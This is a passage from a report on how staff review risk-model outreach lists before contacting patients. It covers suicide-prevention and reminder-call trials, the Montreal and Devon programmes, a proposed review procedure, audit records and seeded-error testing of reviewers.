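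This is not good evidence that the programme caused harm, because the interval includes 1 and the two-year estimate is below 1 (0.92, 0.68 to 1.24). Suicide is rare even among the patients at highest risk. The 12-month analysis included 841 suicides among about 247,000 observations, and Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1.4 million patients. The two-year interval is compatible with a reduction of almost a third.

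Even a very effective programme of this kind would reach few of the patients who die by suicide. Ronald Kessler, who helped build the model, told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients it ranks at highest risk account for 2% to 3% of suicides in the Veterans Health Administration. He argued that applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients would identify three times as many people who later die by suicide, for the same effort. The choice of which patients to rank may therefore matter more than how carefully staff review the ranking.

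### Whether staff completed the reviews

A study of required reviews is hard to interpret without knowing how many took place. VHA's own records for REACH VET, as McCarthy and colleagues report them, show a slow start:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the listing | 86.6% | 97.9% |
| Clinician acknowledged the listing | 50.5% | 90.7% |
| Clinician evaluated the patient's care | 46.1% | 87.5% |
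| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| Staff reached the patient | 32.0% | 60.7% |

At first, more than half the patients on the list had no recorded evaluation, although the programme required one. By the end of 2018 most had one, but staff still had not reached about four in ten patients. The 2021 results therefore average over months of weak and strong practice. A completed template also doesn't show how carefully the clinician read the record.

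Official inspections don't fill this gap. GAO set out to describe the programme and VHA's studies of it. It compared lists and found that REACH VET identified veterans whom VHA's existing suicide risk flag had not, but it did not audit whether clinicians had done the reviews. The department's inspector general, VA OIG, inspected related suicide prevention work in inpatient mental health units, but did not cover the REACH VET list. It recommended that VHA monitor whether staff in those units follow the required steps for identifying risk and complete safety plans, and in January 2026 it recorded both recommendations as implemented.

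Chinman and colleagues describe how VHA tried to enforce STORM reviews. VHA warned a randomly chosen half of the medical centres that if they completed fewer than 97% of required reviews within six months, they would have to accept outside coaching, write an action plan and undergo extra oversight. The other half received the same instruction without the warning. The target covered only the original top 1% of patients. Among the patients added later under a wider cut-off, fewer than a third had a documented review within 127 days.

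Workload is one likely reason for missed reviews. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond. Their lists have only dozens of names and concern suicide risk. A practice with 2,000 names for routine calls should expect to complete a smaller share of its reviews unless it sets aside time for them.

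### Reminder calls with no review

Trials of reminder calls are much closer to ordinary outreach, but most have no review step. Flagel summarises a randomised study by Tarabichi and colleagues (2023) at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland that treats many people on low incomes. A model identified patients with at least a 15% risk of missing an appointment. Schedulers phoned 2,858 of them, and 2,982 received the usual service.

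The calls reduced the rate of missed appointments from 36% to 33%, or about one fewer missed appointment for every 33 patients assigned to a call. Among Black patients, the rate fell from 42% to 36%, or about one fewer for every 17. The model did not use race. Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers led the study, attributes the benefit partly to unequal access to technology, since patients already received text messages and other reminders.

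Nobody checked the list before the calls, but the schedulers could respond to what patients told them. Ideastream Public Media (2023) reports that they offered transport or a remote appointment to patients who mentioned an obstacle. These conversations can correct some of the tool's mistakes without extra work. For example, the call ends quickly if the patient has already confirmed.

A newer trial removed the human caller as well. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) covers 59,994 high-risk patients at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. All received text reminders, and a random group also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The calls reduced missed appointments from 11.3% to 9.6%, with the greatest benefit for the quarter of patients at highest risk.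 An unnecessary automated call costs almost nothing, so a reviewer who removed names from this list would save very little.

*From prediction to practice*, the hospital study of calls before MRI scans, found no difference, but it was too small to contradict these results. It compared 274 patients with 460, so the margin of error was about six percentage points either way, and it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Cleveland.

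These trials show that calling high-risk patients can work without review. Flagel points out that no study has directly compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones, so the trials don't show that the ranking was necessary.

### Doctors reviewing a screening list

One older trial comes close to isolating the effect of review. *Non-Visit-Based Cancer Screening Using a Novel Population Management System* (Atlas, Zai and colleagues, 2014) covered 18 primary care practices in Massachusetts. All of them had the same software, which listed patients overdue for breast, cervical or bowel cancer screening using fixed rules rather than a predictive ranking.

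In nine randomly chosen practices, the software sent reminder letters automatically. In the other nine, doctors first reviewed their own overdue patients. With one click they could send a letter, refer the patient to a staff member for help, or defer screening temporarily or permanently. If a doctor did nothing for eight weeks, the automatic system took over.

Review made no measurable difference to screening. On average, patients were up to date with 81.6% of their tests in the practices with review and 81.4% in those without it. The practices with review sent 12,002 letters, and those without it sent 16,378. Atlas and colleagues concluded that doctors could identify patients who would not have gone for screening anyway.

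Their figures only partly support this. The software put 16,573 patients on the doctors' lists, and 4,571 of them got no letter. Doctors deferred or excluded 1,662 and referred 448 directly to staff. Another 1,764 stopped being overdue before a letter went out, without action by a doctor, and 697 were still on the lists when the study ended. More patients therefore went without a letter because of the wait before sending than because a doctor decided against one.

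The doctors acted on only 48% of the names. Nobody checked whether the patients they deferred did not need screening, and the doctors could not add patients whom the software had missed. Most eligible patients were already up to date with screening, which left little room for improvement. The trial is still the most relevant of those described here, and it suggests that reviewing a fairly simple list may avoid some contacts without improving the outcome.

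### A trial that would isolate review

To measure what review adds, a service would need to assign review at random to one of two groups and keep the tool, initial list, staff and call script the same in both. In one group, staff would call everyone the tool listed. In the other, a reviewer would check and revise the list before staff made the calls.

To measure the effect of a review step, researchers have to randomise patients before the review. In *Effect of Reminding Patients to Complete Fecal Immunochemical Testing*, staff removed 740 names and then randomised the patients who remained, so the trial could compare types of reminder but could not measure the value of the removals. Researchers would also have to count the outcomes of patients whom the reviewer removed. Otherwise a reviewer could appear to improve attendance by removing people who were likely to miss their appointments.

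Several other details matter:

- Both groups should wait equally long before the calls start, since waiting alone shortened the list in Massachusetts.
- Outcomes should come from records that are equally complete for everyone, including patients below the cut-off. The STORM trial shows how contact with staff can change what gets recorded.
- If places are limited, it is better to randomise whole practices than individual patients, because removing one patient gives a place to another.
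- A third group could spend the review time on extra calls. The 100 hours needed to review the invented list of 2,000 patients would pay for another 2,000 three-minute calls.

For reminder calls, such a trial would have to be very large. The nurse in the earlier example removed 97 of the 2,000 patients. If calls prevent 6.4 missed visits per 100 patients, as in the trial by Shah and colleagues, not calling those 97 adds about six missed visits, or 0.3 percentage points across the 2,000. With about a quarter of patients missing appointments, a trial would need roughly 300,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A service would learn more from the blind second check described earlier.

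The full trial makes more sense for care coordination, where a place can matter far more to the patient. The main outcome could be unplanned admissions among all patients registered with each practice, or the share of places that go to patients who fit the programme. In the UK, the service would first have to establish that leaving out the reviewer is lawful under the rules on automated decisions.

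## A documented review procedure for an outreach list

Two health services have published accounts of how staff check a computer-generated list before they contact patients. A hospital clinic in Montreal looks for people who have stopped coming for HIV care, and an NHS trust in Devon offers telephone coaching to people likely to return to its emergency department. Neither account measures how often the staff are wrong when they check the list.

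### Confirming that a patient has left care

The Montreal software sorts patients into high, intermediate and low risk, using test results and other clinical data. High-risk patients appear on the list three months after their last visit, and low-risk patients after twelve. *A type II implementation-effectiveness hybrid quasi-experimental pilot study of a clinical intervention* (Cox, Linthwaite and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse then reads each patient's chart and considers whether the patient is travelling, sees a doctor elsewhere, is homeless or is ill. If the patient is really out of care, she phones him and records the follow-up in the clinic's database.

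The plan sets firm deadlines once staff reach a patient. A high-risk patient sees a nurse within 24 to 48 hours and a doctor within a week of that visit, while a low-risk patient can wait four to six weeks. If nobody answers, staff try again every one, two or four weeks, depending on risk, for up to six months. The plan sets no deadline for the nurse's check itself.

*Implementation of Lost & Found, An Intervention to Reengage Patients* (Linthwaite, Kronfli and colleagues, 2022) describes the first year. In the first month the list had 862 names, and 12% were truly out of care. Many of the others had moved or changed clinics, and some had an appointment booked a week after the three-month limit. From the fifth month the list had about 290 names, and on average 47% were truly out of care. The nurses' checks probably explain part of this improvement, but a coordinator was also correcting the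 database and the rules for listing patients.

From the sixth month, the five nurses checked about 190 names in a typical month, or roughly two-thirds of the list. Checks fell when a nurse was away, and again when two nurses could not open the records on their computers. One nurse made 92% of the calls, although the team had wanted to share the work.

The database also greatly undercounted refusals. Until the ninth month, nurses recorded patients who declined to return as "Other" because they felt the official label, "Unwilling to engage in care", misrepresented people who could not get time off work or had to collect their children.

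### Choosing patients for telephone coaching

In Devon, a model predicts who will return to the emergency department within six months. In *Effectiveness of a targeted telephone-based case management service*, Elston, Gradinger and colleagues (2022) report that staff screened the high-risk patients every day against their hospital records, usually within a week of the emergency visit. Staff judged whether coaching could help and applied a fixed list of exclusions, such as dementia, terminal cancer and recent major surgery.

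The exclusions also covered people who had no telephone or would need an interpreter. A reviewer who applies the interpreter rule correctly will remove every patient who needs one, so checking her individual decisions would not reveal a problem. The service would have to compare language groups to see how many people the rule excludes, and then decide whether to pay for interpreters.

The study has data only on the 808 patients who passed the screening, so it can't show whom the screeners rejected or whether they were right. Only 128 of them accepted the offer. Their emergency visits fell by about 14% relative to those of patients who declined, but the result is compatible with anything from a 37% fall to a 16% rise.

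Coaching of this kind is growing. UCLPartners' *Case studies* reports that one programme has coached more than 6,000 people, and THIS Institute's *AI guided clinical coaching in urgent and emergency care* describes an independent evaluation under way. Such an evaluation would be more useful for oversight if it also published the screeners' rejections and the reasons for them.

### From the list to the first call

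The procedure below fills some of these gaps. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are starting points. It uses the hypothetical care coordination list of 2,000 patients, 100 of whom do not belong on it.

1. **Software removes the obvious mistakes.** It takes out patients who have died, duplicate records and people already in the programme. A computer can match these faster than a nurse, but someone should check a few of the matches every month, because a wrong one removes a patient without anyone noticing.
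2. **The reviewer reads the record before she sees the score.** She makes a provisional judgement, then sees the rank and the tool's main reasons for it. The queue includes some patients from below the cut-off, so she can't assume that everyone in it scored high.
3. **She checks the facts that most often go wrong.** Are the contact details current, and does the patient need an interpreter? Does he already get similar help? Is the record recent and complete? Do his circumstances fit the programme? She looks at one source that the tool did not use, such as hospital letters, because the same record would lead her to the same mistake.
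4. **She chooses an outcome** from the table below and records it.
5. **Callers get the approved names the same day,** in order of priority.

| Outcome | When to use it | What the reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The patient fits, or she is unsure | Usually nothing |
| Remove | A specific fact shows that he does not fit | The fact, its source and a date to reconsider him |
| Move up | He fits, and waiting would be risky | The fact and the latest safe date for a call |
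| Add | He fits but ranks below the cut-off | The fact and how she came across him |
| Refer | He needs something the programme does not offer | The name of the person who has accepted the referral |

A referral can accompany any of the other outcomes. The date on a removal matters because circumstances change. For example, a patient whose daughter looks after him may need a place if she moves away.

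How much else the reviewer should see depends on the task. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, limits information that could bias its staff. Toxicology analysts could once read the whole police file, but now they get bar-coded blood tubes and the type of offence. DNA analysts may still need the full report, because they can use it to decide which part of a shirt to test.

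It seems better for an outreach service to leave patients' names visible and compare groups afterwards. Hiding the names could prevent the kind of selective calling that observers suspected in Manchester, but a nurse then couldn't use what she remembers about a patient, which may be her main advantage over the tool.

At three minutes a record, one full-time nurse needs almost three weeks to read the list. If she releases the list only when she has finished, the patient at the top waits that long for a call he could have had the next day. She should start at the top, with a deadline of two working days for the first 200 names and fifteen for the rest.

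The service also has to decide what happens when the reviewer misses a deadline. For a reminder call, staff should phone the patient anyway. For a care place, the case should go to a named manager, because letting the software decide would defeat the purpose of the review. No patient should drop off the list because nobody reviewed their case.

### What the record should contain

In *Human review*, its guidance for technical and compliance staff, the ICO asks organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including any override and the considerations behind it. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2010) requires people who screen cervical smears to document the result of each case and the total number of slides they examine in each 24-hour period. A daily total would be useful in an outreach log too, because an entry that looks careful is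 less convincing if the same person completed 400 others that day.

Here is a completed entry for an invented patient:

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| List and tool version | Care coordination, 2 November 2026, version 3.1 | Software |
| Patient and rank | Patient 0417, ranked 164 of 100,000; cut-off 2,000 | Software |
| Reviewer | J. Morris, practice nurse | Software |
| Time | 3 November, 10:12 to 10:16; 31st record of the day | Software |
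| Sources opened | GP record, hospital letters | Software |
| Source not available | Community nursing notes | Reviewer |
| Judgement before seeing the rank | Does not fit | Reviewer |
| Outcome | Remove | Reviewer |
| Deciding fact and source | Both admissions this year were for planned knee surgery; surgeon's letter of 14 October confirms full recovery | Reviewer |
| Reconsider on | 1 February 2027, or after any unplanned admission | Reviewer |
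| Possible pattern | Yes: third patient on this list with a high score because of planned surgery; reported to the tool's manager | Reviewer |
| Second reviewer | Agreed, 4 November, without seeing the first decision | Second reviewer |

The software fills in whatever it can, so the nurse types only a few lines. A drop-down menu would be quicker and make the reasons easier to count, but staff who dislike the choices may pick "Other", as the Montreal nurses did. A service that uses a menu should read the "Other" entries every month and reword the options that reviewers avoid.

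A box marked "reviewed" shows only that someone clicked it. A nurse who spent 100 hours on the list and one who ticked all 2,000 boxes in an afternoon would leave identical records. Recorded times help tell them apart, although a nurse can leave a record open while she answers the phone. A note of the fact that decided each case is much better evidence, because a colleague can open the surgeon's letter and see whether it supports removing the patient from the list.

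Most patients stay on the list, so asking the nurse for a fact after every "keep" decision would slow the review badly. The software could instead ask after about one in twenty of these decisions, chosen at random. The nurse would not know in advance which patients it would ask about, so she would have a reason to read every record.

### Checking the reviewers and the tool

A second reviewer should judge some cases without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this "blind verification" for firearms evidence. In outreach, a second reviewer is most useful for checking decisions to remove patients from the list before they take effect.

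In the earlier example, the nurse made 40 correct removals and 57 mistaken ones, which raised the number of errors from 100 to 117. Suppose each removal also needed the agreement of a second nurse who was exactly as accurate as the first. The second nurse would confirm about 16 of the 40 correct removals but only about 2 of the 57 mistaken ones. The list would then have about 86 errors, compared with 100 before the review.

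The gain is smaller if the same record misleads both nurses. The second nurse should also see about 100 patients whom the first nurse kept, mixed in with the 97 removals. Otherwise she will know that every name is a proposed removal. Reviewing both groups takes about ten hours.

Reviewing the below-the-line sample of 299 records takes another 15 hours. If the sample usually turns up about three omissions, the service could treat eight or more in a month as an alarm. Chance would produce a false alarm in about one month in a hundred. If the tool's omission rate tripled, the alarm would go off in about two months out of three.

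Twenty **seeded errors** a month are enough for a rough estimate of reviewers' detection rate within half a year. If reviewers find 48 of the 120 errors seeded in that time, their detection rate is probably between 31% and 49%.

**Comparing groups** should cover every step from the ranking to the phone call. Suppose 200 people on the list speak little English, and reviewers remove 20 of them (10%) but only 77 of the other 1,800 (4%). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a manager should read the recorded reasons. She may find "could not understand patient" where the service should have booked an interpreter. Even if the removal rates match, she needs the call records, because callers may skip people the reviewers approved. Comparisons involving small groups will need a year's figures to be informative.

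**Suspending the list** is the right response when the tool fails. One credible report of a fault that could affect many patients, such as a broken data feed, should be enough to stop new calls while someone investigates. An alarm from the below-the-line sample should also be enough, once a second person has confirmed the omissions.

If seeded errors and second reviews show that the nurses are making the list worse, the service should stop letting them remove patients until it has retrained them. Meanwhile, it can keep calling everyone the tool selected. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) similarly requires cervical smear screeners who keep failing their tests to get further training and score at least 90% on a set of 20 slides. A laboratory that ignores this can lose Medicare payments for the work.

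Stopping the list can harm patients too, because nobody calls them in the meantime. The ICO suggests preparing a fallback and agreeing how long staff will use it. For outreach, the fallback might be last month's reviewed list, or a simple rule such as calling the patients who have gone longest without contact from staff.

### Seeding errors without harming anyone

In a careless test, a planted error that the reviewer misses could lead a clerk to phone a stranger or offer a scarce place to someone who doesn't exist. The Houston laboratory faced a similar risk, because a test-fired cartridge case could have linked a real gun to an invented crime.

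By the end of 2018, the laboratory's staff had completed about 900 fake cases without knowing which cases were fake. A separate quality team invents the names and case details, and police officers agree to lend their names to the requests. For cartridge cases, the laboratory uses guns with no history in the national ballistics database, so a test cannot produce a false match. It also removes the fake fingerprint records from the regional database after each round.

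Realistic tests turned out to be difficult to make. An analyst spotted several fake blood samples because they arrived together with nearly consecutive case numbers, and a member of staff who lifts fingerprints recognised a test because "no one holds a crowbar like this". The team now spreads the samples out, and toxicologists recognised fewer than 5% of the first 317 as tests. They also got all 317 right. That may reflect excellent work, but a service whose reviewers find every seeded error should also check whether the errors are too easy to find.

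An outreach service can adapt these methods as follows:

- A quality lead who does not review patients creates the test cases and keeps the only list of them.
- She bases them on real past errors, with new names and shifted dates, and never alters a living patient's record.
- The cases exist only in the review software. Each has a hidden marker and a phone number that rings on the quality lead's desk.
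- The software deletes all marked cases before it sends names to the callers. Someone then checks that the number of names sent equals the number of real patients approved.
- Test cases come on top of the 2,000 real names, so no patient loses a place to one.
- If a reviewer refers a test patient to another service, the quality lead intercepts the referral.
- The service keeps test cases out of its activity figures and out of any data it later uses to retrain the tool.

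Reviewers should know that the service plants errors, but not when. They also need a firm instruction to treat every odd record as real, because a nurse may otherwise dismiss a genuine patient as a test. A nurse who suspects a test can report this separately after making her decision.

Houston aims for fake cases to make up 5% of the work. On the invented list, that would mean 100 seeded errors alongside 100 real ones, enough to distort the detection rate. Seeding 20 errors a month changes the task much less.

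### Matching the effort to the stakes

Few services could justify all of this for reminder calls. The table suggests how the work might differ.

| | Reminder call | Scarce care place |
|---|---|---|
| Check before contact | Software removes cancelled and confirmed appointments | Clerk corrects administrative facts, then a nurse reads every listed record |
| Other corrections | The caller makes them during the call | The nurse makes them before the call |
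| Removing a patient | One person, with a recorded fact | Two people who agree |
| Missed review deadline | Staff call anyway | A named manager decides |
| Audit of listed patients | 100 random records a month | Second review of all removals and about 100 others |
| Below-the-line sample | 299 records every three months | 299 records every month |
| Seeded errors | None | 20 a month |
| Approximate review time | 10 hours a month | 126 hours a month |

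126 hours is a lot of time for a review that correctly removes only about 16 people. Counting staff time alone, the review breaks even if each place takes about eight hours of the team's work. Care coordination can easily take longer than that, and the review also adds some patients whom the tool missed. Something closer to the left-hand column would suit a service that offers two short phone calls and a leaflet.

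### Reviewing every case or a good sample

People who favour reviewing every case can point to Montreal, where a sample from the first month's list would have shown the clinic that about seven in eight names were wrong, but not which patients to phone. To find those patients, somebody had to open each chart. Sampling also leaves errors uncorrected for patients outside the sample, even if the average error rate is low. In the UK there is also a legal reason to review every case when the decisions are significant. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, summarising the ICO's draft guidance, notes that ad hoc spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement.

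Reviewing a sample gives a nurse more time for each patient. In the 100 hours she spends on 2,000 quick checks, she could examine 600 patients for ten minutes each, including many below the cut-off. She could phone another hospital when a record looked incomplete, and a colleague could repeat some of the reviews without seeing her findings. The service would learn how often the tool goes wrong and for whom, which it may never learn from a hurried check of the whole list.

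A policy of checking every name can also become unplanned sampling. The Montreal nurses were supposed to confirm every name but managed about two-thirds. When short of staff, they sensibly put high-risk patients first, so the names they checked were not a random sample and could not represent the rest.

Each side is right about a different problem. Reviewers have to read an individual case to correct that patient's record, but they need a sample to measure errors among 98,000 people whose records nobody has time to read. American laboratories that screen cervical smears do both. One person reads every slide, and a second person re-examines at least 10% of those that seemed normal, including some from higher-risk patients, before the results go out. The first reader does not know which slides the laboratory will choose.

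An outreach service could likewise start by reviewing every listed patient for three months, because a new list may be as poor as Montreal's. For reminder calls, it could then move to reviewing samples if a careful audit of 300 random names finds no more than 15 that don't belong. It should return to full review after any change to the tool or its data, or if a later audit finds twice that error rate. For scarce care places, it should keep reviewing every listed patient's record. If the nurses can't keep up, it should shorten the list or hire help before reducing the review. In both cases, it should keep checking a sample of patients below the line.
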